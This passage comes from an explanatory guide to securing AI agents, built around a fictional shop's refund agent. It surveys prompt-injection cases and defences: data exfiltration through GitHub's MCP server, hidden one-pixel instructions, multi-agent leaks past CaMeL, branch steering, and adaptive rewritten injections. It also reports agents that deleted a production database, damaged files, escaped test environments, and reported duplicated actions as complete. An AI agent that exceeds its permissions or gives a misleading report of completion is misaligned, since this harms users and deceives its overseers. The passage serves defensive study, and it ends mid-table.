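The data behind a call can also change between the authorisation check and execution, even if the arguments stay the same. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, suppose two requests each ask for a $60 refund on the same $100 order. If the policy service evaluates both before either refund goes through, it finds no earlier refund and approves both, for a total of $120.

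Agents make such gaps longer because the model has to respond between calls. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) found that 56 of 66 simulated office tasks could involve this problem. Combining a check and the action that followed it into one tool reduced the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. A shorter gap makes a conflict less likely, but only the Payments service can rule one out for refunds, by checking the total and recording the new refund in one indivisible step.

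### Who may write the policy

Anyone who can edit the policy can change every limit in it. Dana, the support manager, knows the shop's refund rules best, but she probably can't write policy code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that across agent products, end users write rules in ordinary language and usually rely on the model to obey them, while software enforces developers' rules exactly.

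In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small hand-written checks on arguments and database records improved both safety and the rate of completed tasks. Writing such exact rules takes work, however. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks automatically, points out that hand-written checks make the policy engineer the bottleneck.

Having an agent draft the rules would help with that, but it raises the question of who approves them. In Progent, a language model drafts and updates the rules and ordinary software enforces them, as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains, but any expansion requires approval. Lee and Lee go further and propose that an agent should never have the power to put a policy into force, even one it drafted. They are concerned that an attacker could plant an instruction in the data the drafting agent reads, and that a busy reviewer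 might then approve the result.

A policy can also start allowing more requests when its text hasn't changed. Lee and Lee made 90 single edits to a data-sharing policy and the classifications it relied on, then compared the decisions on 344,512 possible requests before and after each edit. Six of the edits only moved a data field into a less sensitive category. All six allowed requests that had been forbidden, and a program that compared only the policy's text missed them all. The researchers designed the edits themselves, so the test shows that the loophole exists but not how often anyone would use it.

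The fictional shop could have the same loophole if its policy allows refunds only on products marked "returnable" in the catalogue. An agent that can edit the catalogue could then make any product refundable, so a change to that label needs the same review as a change to the policy.

Comparing the old and new text also has limits. Of the 84 edits to the policy's wording, 69 had a real effect. A program that looked for a narrow set of changes missed 33 of those 69. A broader version caught them all, but it also flagged the 15 edits that changed nothing. The shop would rarely change its refund policy, so the extra reviews would add little work.

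### Decision logs

A decision log records what the decision point decided and on what basis. An ordinary service log might show that the shop refunded order A-1042. The decision log would also include the exact arguments, the customer and agent in the token, the policy version, the facts used and the decision. It should include refusals, since a run of denied refunds may be the first sign of an attack.

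Fatmi's log is append-only, and each record contains a hash of the one before it. If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. The system can also replay past actions under a new policy without rerunning the agent. The shop could use this to count how many of last month's refunds a $60 limit would have blocked.

Replay requires the facts as they stood at the time, such as how much the shop had already refunded. Fatmi's sample record contains only a hash of the system's state, which can confirm that a saved copy is unchanged but can't recreate it. The shop would therefore have to store the facts as well, and restrict who may read them because they include customers' orders and payments.

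## Keeping untrusted input away from sensitive data and actions

An agent can do harm using only calls that its permissions allow. If the refund agent may look up any order and send email, an injected instruction can make it email another customer's data to an outsider, even though each call passes its permission check.

A data-flow boundary is a rule about where information may go and what it may influence, however many steps it takes, whereas a permission governs one action. The shop needs two such rules. Order details may go only to the customer who placed the order and to staff, and text written by a customer may not determine which tools the agent calls. Forbidding the agent to both search and send, as in the Agentic Principal Chain, approximates the first rule, but it blocks every email after a search, including harmless ones.

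### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) describes three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. GitHub's official MCP server combined all three. It could read private code, read public issues that anyone can write, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private code to outsiders.

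Vendors usually fix such a flaw by blocking the route through which data could leave, according to Willison, but people who combine tools from several MCP servers have no vendor to do this for them. It is also hard to find every route. For example, an agent that can load an image from the web can leak stolen data by putting it in the image's URL.

The trifecta concerns theft of data, so it leaves out an injection that makes the refund agent pay a false claim. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening two of the properties. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of the three properties below in one session. If it needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to validate them. The refund agent has all three:

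| Property | Where the refund agent gets it | How the shop could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A: processes untrustworthy inputs | The support inbox | Accept requests only through a form with fixed choices |
| B: can access sensitive systems or private data | The Orders and Payments services | Let the agent answer only general questions |
| C: changes state or communicates externally | Refunds and emails | Have staff approve every refund and email |

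The second change would leave the shop without a refund agent, and the third would give staff about 500 refunds a day to approve. The first works if customers will use the form.

Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. A coding agent that reads only its company's files does not process untrusted input (property A), so it satisfies the rule, but it could still delete a production database, as PocketOS's agent did.

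### Splitting the refund agent in two

The shop can keep its inbox by separating reading from acting. One component, the reader, is a language model with no tools. It receives the customer's message and returns only typed fields:

```json
{ "request": "refund", "order_id": "A-1042", "reason": "damaged" }
```

The schema allows three values for `request` ("refund", "order_status" and "other"), three values for `reason`, and a four-digit order number. Ordinary software checks the reader's output and sends staff anything that is invalid or has "other" as its `request` value.

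The second component, the actor, never receives the message. It looks up the order, takes the price from the shop's records and calls `issue_refund`. It then sends a standard email to the address on the customer's account. The actor could be a second language model, but ordinary code would do for a job this regular.

An attacker who fully controls the reader can now choose among 90,000 valid outputs, nearly all of which differ only in the order number. None of them contains an email address, an amount or the name of a tool. The fields still come from an untrusted message, so the actor depends on the Payments service to check them. If the shop added a free-text `summary` field and the actor were a language model, an injection could reach the actor through that field.

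### Following labels through the agent

Information-flow control is more general than splitting an agent by hand, which suits one fixed job. Software attaches labels to data and updates them as the agent works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in Microsoft's FIDES system. Each piece of data gets an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of people who may read it.

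When the agent derives new data from several sources, the result is untrusted if any source was. Its permitted readers are those who may read every source. If Tom placed order A-1024, the shop's labels would combine like this:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's message | Untrusted | Maria, staff |
| Maria's order, A-1042 | Trusted | Maria, staff |
| Tom's order, A-1024 | Trusted | Tom, staff |
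| A reply based on Maria's message and her order | Untrusted | Maria, staff |
| A reply based on both orders | Trusted | Staff |

Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic ones:

1. A consequential call, such as a refund, may run only if untrusted data influenced neither the decision to make it nor its arguments.
2. A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

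The second policy stops the agent from emailing Maria a reply based on both orders. But under the first, the software would block every refund, including hers. Once the agent reads a customer's message, its whole context becomes untrusted, because nobody can tell which words in it affected the model's next choice.

FIDES keeps the planning model's context trusted by hiding untrusted results from it. The planner sees a variable name in place of each result. It can pass the variable to a tool, or have a separate model without tools answer a question about the contents. The answer's label includes its type, because a yes or no carries one bit of information and leaves little room for an injected instruction. A four-digit order number carries about 13 bits. A policy can therefore accept untrusted answers of narrow types while rejecting free text. The planner can also read the variable's full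 contents, but its context then becomes untrusted.

FIDES controls only the direct movement of data, so someone who can observe which calls the agent makes may still infer information from them. For example, a refund reveals that the order qualified for one.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and others presented in 2025, builds on a pattern that Willison proposed two years earlier. In that pattern, a privileged model plans and calls tools without seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in this pattern. If a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address with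 their own. The plan stays the same, but the agent sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL therefore controls the data as well as the plan. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before anything reads the untrusted data. For the refund agent, the program might be:

```python
message = read_message(ticket)
fields = ask_quarantined_model("Extract the refund request", message)
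order = look_up_order(fields.order_id)
if order.refundable:
    issue_refund(order.id, order.price_cents, fields.reason)
else:
    pass_to_staff(ticket)
```

An interpreter runs the program, and nothing in Maria's message can add a line to it. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy function allows or denies each tool call. In the example with Bob, the policy might allow only known addresses and ask the user about any others.

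Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the program before it runs. Their system could reject a plan that issues a refund without looking up the order, and return an example of the failure so that the model can repair the plan. CaMeL alone would detect a forbidden call only when the program reached it, after the earlier steps had taken time and money.

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An injected instruction in the database reached the first two agents as data and did not change their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and emailed the applicants' details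 to an outsider.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. Its interpreter refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack counts below leave out cases that the benchmark had misjudged, and the other columns show the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

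| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policies, nothing hidden | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data in variables restored some of the task completion lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Without policy checks, 21 attacks on FIDES succeeded because the planner could read the untrusted data in a variable and then continue acting.

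Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *AgentSys* (2026), which also presents a competing defence, reports a similar completion rate for CaMeL of about 30%. The set-up may explain some of the gap. CaMeL's planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it needed fuller descriptions of that output than the benchmarks supplied.

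The same researchers tested newer models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks per model. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. When each agent had its own CaMeL, the rate was 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and zero for the other two. Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack on all five models tested.

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by less than one additional point.

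These figures may understate how much the newest models need such a defence, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, whereas a real attacker can adjust the wording until something works. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite injections after each attempt. A filter called PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Defences that restrict what an agent may do generally held up better.

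FIDES and CaMeL don't have to recognise an injection, so new wording alone shouldn't defeat them, but a bug in the tracking software could. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even when untrusted data determined which branch of the program set it.

### A false order number in a valid field

Suppose a customer claims that order A-1024 is theirs. The reader returns "A-1024", which fits the schema. A label records where the number came from but not whether the claim is true, so the shop still needs the Payments service to check who owns the order.

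False content in untrusted data can also determine which branch of a CaMeL plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) examines this problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen, where false content on a page can steer the agent down a harmful path already in its plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) addresses this with COBRA, which sets limits for each branch in advance, such as the permitted web domains and tool arguments. The shop could limit its refund branch to the ticket author's own orders and to a maximum of $100.

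Trusted data doesn't guarantee a sound decision. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must change a bank password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions from the agent because they were untrusted. The agent, running on GPT-4o, judged a payment suspicious from its amount alone and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the agent had used only trusted data.

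### Instructions that legitimately arrive by email

Every refund request is an instruction from an untrusted source. The redesigned agent can act on these requests because the shop decided in advance which ones a customer may make. This approach fails if Dana, the support manager, tells an agent to "make the changes in the supplier's email", because the email then determines what the agent does.

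Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often on tasks where the user doesn't name the action than on tasks where the user does. FIDES blocks many tasks of the first kind by design. Most of its failures in the banking tests were intended, because those tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, Microsoft's successor to FIDES. Its planner has access to the policies and labels and can take them into account when planning. Users can also endorse text. For example, if an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can mark the email as trusted once instead of approving ten actions. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 57.1% for FIDES. Across all completed tasks, PRUDENTIA needed an average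 of 7.3 approvals per run of the benchmark, compared with 41.3 for FIDES.

Endorsing a text means endorsing everything in it, including parts that a person may not see. Willison describes an attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity that hid its instructions on a web page in text one pixel high. Dana would therefore need to see the text exactly as the model receives it, along with its source.

The shop could also narrow the task. If Dana asks only for price changes, a reader can turn the email into a list of product numbers and prices, and ordinary code can reject any change above 10%. The supplier could still send a wrong price, but an injected sentence could no longer make the agent export the customer list.

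### Limiting network connections

Labels protect only the calls that pass through the label-tracking software. An agent that can run scripts might open its own connection, so the network needs a boundary too. The usual method blocks all outgoing traffic (egress) except to a short list of destinations. The shop's reader needs to reach only its model provider. The actor needs to reach only the Orders, Payments and Email services, plus a model provider if it uses a model.

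An attacker can still steal data through a permitted destination. In the GitHub case, the data left through GitHub, so a list of permitted destinations that included GitHub would not have stopped it. The shop's Email service can reach any address, so the actor may email only the address on the customer's account. For a travel assistant that browses the web, Meta suggests allowing only URLs that trusted sources have returned. An agent that builds its own URLs could put private data in them.

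Testing and production should have separate networks, credentials and data. A staging network that blocked Railway's API would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent's token permitted. Agents have also escaped test environments and reached outside systems, so the shop's test machines should hold fake orders and no production credentials.

Developers may have to turn on such protection themselves. Sophos notes that OpenClaw can run tool calls in separate containers, but this is optional, and OpenClaw's documentation says the containers are "not a perfect security boundary".

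### When the lost usefulness is worth it

Most of the lost tasks in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues failed because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can add a step after an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the paths in its program. In several maintenance tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, and the coordinating agent's program continued without detecting the substitution.

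Defences reduce task completion more when the work is open-ended. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on less predictable tasks, and every defended agent that used GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the undefended one. The paper that Willison (2025) discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* openly accepts this loss and recommends designs that prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

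The defences also use more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. PRUDENTIA cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task with GPT-4o, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for an agent that had labels and policies but hid nothing. At 500 requests a day, the shop would pay about $19 to $31 daily instead of $2 to $5, a small increase compared with $20,000 in refunds.

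Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison with undefended agents is unfair to these defences, because undefended agents in serious use already ask a person before consequential actions. With GPT-5, an ordinary agent that had to ask before each such action completed 35.1% of tasks without help, compared with 72.7% for PRUDENTIA. The argument holds for approvals meant to stop attacks, but a person may also notice that the agent has misunderstood the request, which a label can't detect.

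The split hardly limits the refund agent, because its steps barely change from one request to the next and staff already handle the exceptions. It would limit an agent investigating the slow checkout page much more, since each result determines where that agent looks next. The shop could instead let that agent plan freely, but block its outgoing connections and give it only a test copy of the site with no customer data.

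## Retries, transactions and undo

A refund agent that stays within its permissions can still pay the same refund twice, or pay one that the shop regrets an hour later. Whether the shop can repair the mistake depends on the kind of action:

- An action is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once.
- It is reversible if someone can restore exactly the state that existed before it.
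- It is compensable if a later action can offset its effect but not erase it.
- It is irreversible if neither restoration nor compensation is possible.

Classical automated planning uses a looser test of reversibility, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the starting state (*POLAR*, 2026). *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can write it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. A refund fails the last two conditions because the shop needs the customer's bank to get the money back and the customer has already received it.

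| Operation | Safe to repeat? | Can the shop take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Read message, look up order | Yes | There is nothing to take back |
| Mark an order as refunded | Yes | Yes, if nobody has acted on the new status |
| Issue refund | No, unless the service recognises repeats | At best by charging the customer again |
| Send email | No | No, a second email can only correct the first |

*Task-State Governance* (2026) classes completed financial settlements as irreversible. An idempotent action can also be irreversible. For example, deleting a volume twice does no more harm than deleting it once, but the first deletion may permanently destroy the data.

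Many tools that agents use take actions that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 MCP tools and judged that 203 did more than read. They put 115 of those in their least recoverable class, which includes any tool that delivers content to outsiders. These labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of the reviewed labels matched the originals, and most of the others rated the tool's actions as harder to undo.

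### When the reply to a refund is lost

Suppose Priya ordered two lamps at $40 each and one arrived broken:

1. The agent calls `issue_refund` for $40.
2. The Payments service pays the $40 and sends its reply.
3. The network loses the reply, and the host reports a timeout.
4. The agent repeats the call.
5. The service pays another $40.

The $80 total is no more than Priya paid and is below the $100 cap, so none of the shop's limits blocks the second payment. If she had bought only one lamp, the rule against refunding more than the price would have blocked it.

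An idempotency key prevents the second payment. The caller attaches a unique label, such as `case-7731-lamp-1`, to the request, and the service records the key and the refund together. If another request arrives with the same key and amount, the service returns the original refund number and pays nothing. If the amount has changed, it rejects the request. The Payments service also has to pass a key to its payment provider, since that connection can lose a reply too.

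The shop's contract already tells the agent to look up the order when the outcome of a request is unknown. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the same precaution into software that checks whether an action took effect before repeating it. The check works if the refund has gone through by then, but the first request may still be in a queue. The agent would then find no refund and send a second request, and the customer would eventually be refunded twice.

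Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that an agent cannot rule out a duplicate refund just by checking before it retries. The first request may never arrive, or it may arrive very late, and until it arrives the agent sees the same thing in both cases. To complete the task in the first case, the agent must eventually resend the request, so it will also resend it in the second, and the refund will happen twice. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees that no request can take longer than a known time to arrive.

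### Where to make the key

A key prevents a duplicate refund only if every attempt uses the same one, so the model is a poor choice for generating it. In Li's tests, agents reused their original key after such a delay in 432 cases and caused no duplicates. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate. Two agents made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both duplicated the action.

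Restoring an agent from a saved checkpoint causes the same problem. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a payment to a recipient who also controlled a service that the agent used afterwards. That service crashed the agent, and the host restored it to a point before the payment. In all ten trials, the agent then generated a new transaction identifier and paid again. Ten runs without a restoration produced no duplicate payments. The test used one fairly small model, but any agent that has lost its record of the first identifier is likely to generate another.

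The host could instead compute the key from the arguments, as one method in *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) does. The key then changes whenever the model rewords the request. If the agent gives the reason as "damaged" the first time and "returned" the second, the service receives two different keys and pays twice. This method can also block a legitimate refund. If Priya's second lamp is broken too, a $40 refund for it would have the same arguments and therefore the same key. The service would return the old refund number without paying, and the agent would wrongly tell Priya that her money was on its way.

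The key should therefore identify the intended refund rather than the wording of the call. The host can create a key for each returned item when it opens the refund case, store it outside the agent's context and checkpoints, and attach it to every attempt at that refund. Li similarly recommends that the host set one key per intention and replace any key the model supplies.

### Measured recovery rates

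Li ran 25,930 simulated tasks with nine models, telling them to perform every action exactly once. When the reply to a completed action was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. In a test of four models, offering an idempotency key on every operation, with no other change, reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% of runs.

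When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting before checking worked less well than keys that the host attached automatically. Even an hour's wait prevented duplicates in only 84% of runs, and tasks took 50 minutes on average. The keys prevented duplicates in 94% of runs, and tasks took a minute and a half.

Being able to check sometimes made duplicates more likely. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of the unkeyed actions they could look up afterwards, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a person.

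Sah and colleagues report much worse results for lost replies, partly because some of their tests resend a failed call automatically. Li found the same effect. Automatic retries that were not reported to the model lowered the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once, from 72% to 50%. Such retries also add load to a service that may already be overloaded.

The following table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in four of Sah and colleagues' workflows, counting only runs where the model succeeded without a fault:

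| Method | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with a key, if the service supports one | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Most services in the full set of twelve workflows ignored the keys. When Sah and colleagues added key support to every service, recovery from lost replies rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates.

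Keys did not help with operations that stopped partway. In one workflow, a failed Git command left behind a lock file that blocked every later attempt. The refund tool would have a similar problem if it paid Priya and crashed before updating her order.

### Sagas

Engineers had a method for multi-step operations long before agents. Long database transactions tie up resources that shorter ones need. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, each of which takes effect immediately. The database guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions amend what was done. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* extends the idea from one database to several services, using trip bookings as its example.

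A coordinator, which can be ordinary software, runs the steps and keeps track of them. Priya's refund would have three:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Orders service marks the lamp "refund pending" | Change it back to "delivered" |
| 2 | The Payments service refunds $40 | Charge $40 |
| 3 | The Email service tells Priya about the refund | Send a correction |

If the Payments service rejects the refund, the coordinator changes the lamp's status back and the saga ends. If the email fails, the coordinator should retry it or leave it to staff, because undoing the refund would mean charging Priya again. The email comes last because the shop can't recall it.

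A compensation can also fail. Suppose an employee discovers after step 2 that Priya's photograph of the broken lamp came from another website. The coordinator tries to charge her $40, but her bank declines. If the coordinator then changed the lamp back to "delivered", the shop's records would show no refund and Priya could claim again. The coordinator should retry the charge with the charge's own key. If that fails, it should stop, record that Priya still has the refund, and hand the case to a person, though the shop may still lose the $40.

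A saga also exposes its intermediate states, so another program might read "refund pending" and act on it before the coordinator changes it back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that undoing one agent's work becomes hard when its actions are interleaved with those of other agents. It also proposes that permission for an action should imply permission for its compensation. In the shop, an agent allowed only to pay customers could then charge them too. It is safer to give only the coordinator permission to compensate.

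*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adds compensation to existing agents automatically. It logs every tool call and, after an error, runs the compensation paired with each one. If it can't find a compensation for a call, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which would be wrong for the shop's email tool. Waghmare and Sufi take the safer approach of putting any call they don't recognise in the least recoverable class.

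### Delayed deletion, staging, dry runs and snapshots

Compensation repairs an effect after it has happened. Other techniques delay the effect, preview it or keep a copy of what it replaces:

| Technique | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | The service removes the data from use now and destroys it later | An outage until someone restores the data |
| Staging | Changes wait in a private copy or a queue until someone or something accepts them | Later steps can't use results that don't exist yet |
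| Dry run | The service reports what a command would do without doing it | The data changes between the dry run and the real one |
| Snapshot | A saved copy allows a return to an earlier state | Restoring it erases later work |

Railway's 48-hour wait before destroying a volume is an example of delayed deletion. Restoring a snapshot is risky because it can erase changes made after the snapshot was taken. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent edits a file, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and someone restores the agent's snapshot. The file returned exactly to its earlier state, without the colleague's paragraph. Merging the versions preserved both edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a human decision. If the shop restored a whole orders database to undo one wrong status, it would lose every order placed since the snapshot.

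*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies staging to an agent's entire task. The agent edits files in a private copy, and its emails and other external actions wait in an outbox. At the end, software checks everything together and either releases it all or discards it. This can reveal problems that no single call shows, such as a message based on a log file that contained a password. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, compared with 14 for a set of existing defences. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is unlikely to carry over to other work. Once Cordon has released an email, it can only record the email or help compensate for it.

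Agents that repair servers especially need undo, because their first attempt may make a fault worse. In *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), one agent tries a repair of up to 20 commands, and software uses alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines to measure the fault's severity before and after the repair. If the severity has risen, a separate undo agent reverses the commands in order. STRATUS rejects any action that has no undo, or replaces it with one that does. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

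On two benchmarks, STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents, and Chen and colleagues credit much of this to its ability to undo a repair and try another. Its safety guarantee assumes that every undo works perfectly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. The guarantee also covers only the state after each attempt. In one example, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30, and customers would have suffered the worse outage until the undo brought it back to 15.

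### Agents that only propose changes

An agent does not have to make changes itself. In the design that dos Santos Filho presents in *ESAA* (2026), the agent returns a proposal in a fixed JSON format. A deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, then takes over:

1. It checks the proposal against a schema and against the rules for that type of task.
2. If the proposal breaks a rule, the program rejects it and records the rejection.
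3. Otherwise it makes the change and adds an event to a log that nobody may edit.
4. It recalculates the current state of the project from the log.
5. It replays the whole log and compares hashes to confirm that the stored state matches.

Event sourcing keeps the log as the authoritative record and derives the current state from it. A correction is a new event, so the log keeps both the mistake and the repair.

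For refunds, the program would record "refund approved", send the payment request with the key from the refund case, and then record "refund paid". If it crashed between the two records, it would find an approval with no recorded payment when it restarted, and could safely send the same request again. Replaying the log must only rebuild the shop's records, not send the refunds again, and it can't recover money already refunded.

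The evidence for ESAA is thin. Dos Santos Filho describes two software projects, one of which had completed 31 of its 50 tasks. The program rejected no proposals in either project, which shows that the agents could follow the format, but not that the checks would stop a harmful change. The log also doesn't protect the shop if its rules accept a valid refund for the wrong customer.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) uses the same division of labour to repair microservices. Its agents can express only seven kinds of repair action, and a small trusted program checks each plan before anything runs.

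### 290 reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as actual harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label them all, and reviewed its output.

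A report could have several causes. The model contributed to 168 reports, for example by deleting files when the user had asked to archive them. The agent's host software contributed to 218. Some hosts blocked the built-in tool for reading a file but let the agent read it with a shell command. Gaps in human review contributed to 105, usually because the user had turned approvals off.

Among the reports of harm or attacks where the outcome was known, 40% involved damage that nobody could fully repair, 29% involved damage that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% involved damage that was easy to repair. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known.

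Zhong and colleagues then built a filesystem, YoloFS, that stages every change an agent makes. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. The user reviews the remaining changes at the end. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, but the user could still reject the changes. Without YoloFS, it caused the damage in ten tasks and stopped to ask in one. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes would be much harder to spot in a real project.

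Like the catalogue of 199 agent incidents, the 290 reports don't show how often agents cause damage. They can't be used to rank products either. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Gemini in 32, but Claude Code may have had more users or a busier place to report problems. The 40% figure may be too high for damage in general, since people have little reason to report a file they restored in a minute. Secret leaks are probably underreported, because victims may never notice them.

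### Can undo replace approval?

Zhong and colleagues argue that an agent that can undo its file changes does not need to ask permission for each one. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about as often. The user also judges the actual changes instead of guessing what a command will do.

The saving is much smaller for other kinds of work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded attack-free runs from two benchmarks of office and customer service tasks. Asking before every change would have required 1,895 approvals. Their rules, which depend on how recoverable each action is, would have required 1,904. Saving copies of files in advance removed only one of these requests, because few actions were private file edits.

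Undo also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. In Li's tests, agents that had duplicated an action reported the task as complete in 90% of cases, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to check.

For some actions, undo can't replace approval. It can't withdraw an email, a leaked order history or a public post, and it can't guarantee the return of a payment or restore data that has no separate copy. An outage harms customers even if engineers later restore everything. Granting a permission on the assumption that someone can revoke it later is also risky, because an attacker may use it first. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

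The shop can move some actions out of this group by delaying them. If refunds waited in an outbox for an hour, about 20 would be waiting at any time. Staff who noticed a fault within 30 minutes could cancel every refund it had caused. The confirmation emails would have to wait too. The delay helps only if staff can detect the fault from the waiting refunds. If they usually learn of errors from the bank balance or from customers, the delay would also postpone discovery by an hour.

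## Where a person should approve an action

An approval point is a step at which execution waits for a person's decision. If the person refuses or doesn't answer, the action doesn't happen. A shop can't recall an email or make a customer's bank return a refund, so it can only stop a mistaken one before it's sent.

Mandatory approval makes an agent wait for a person's decision, while other kinds of oversight let it continue. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six security agencies wrote together in May 2026, lists mandatory approval separately from live monitoring and from auditing after the task. An agent may also stop to ask a question, but then the model determines whether a person gets to decide on the action.

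| Kind of oversight | Does the action wait? | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Approval point | Always | A $500 refund waits for Dana, the support manager |
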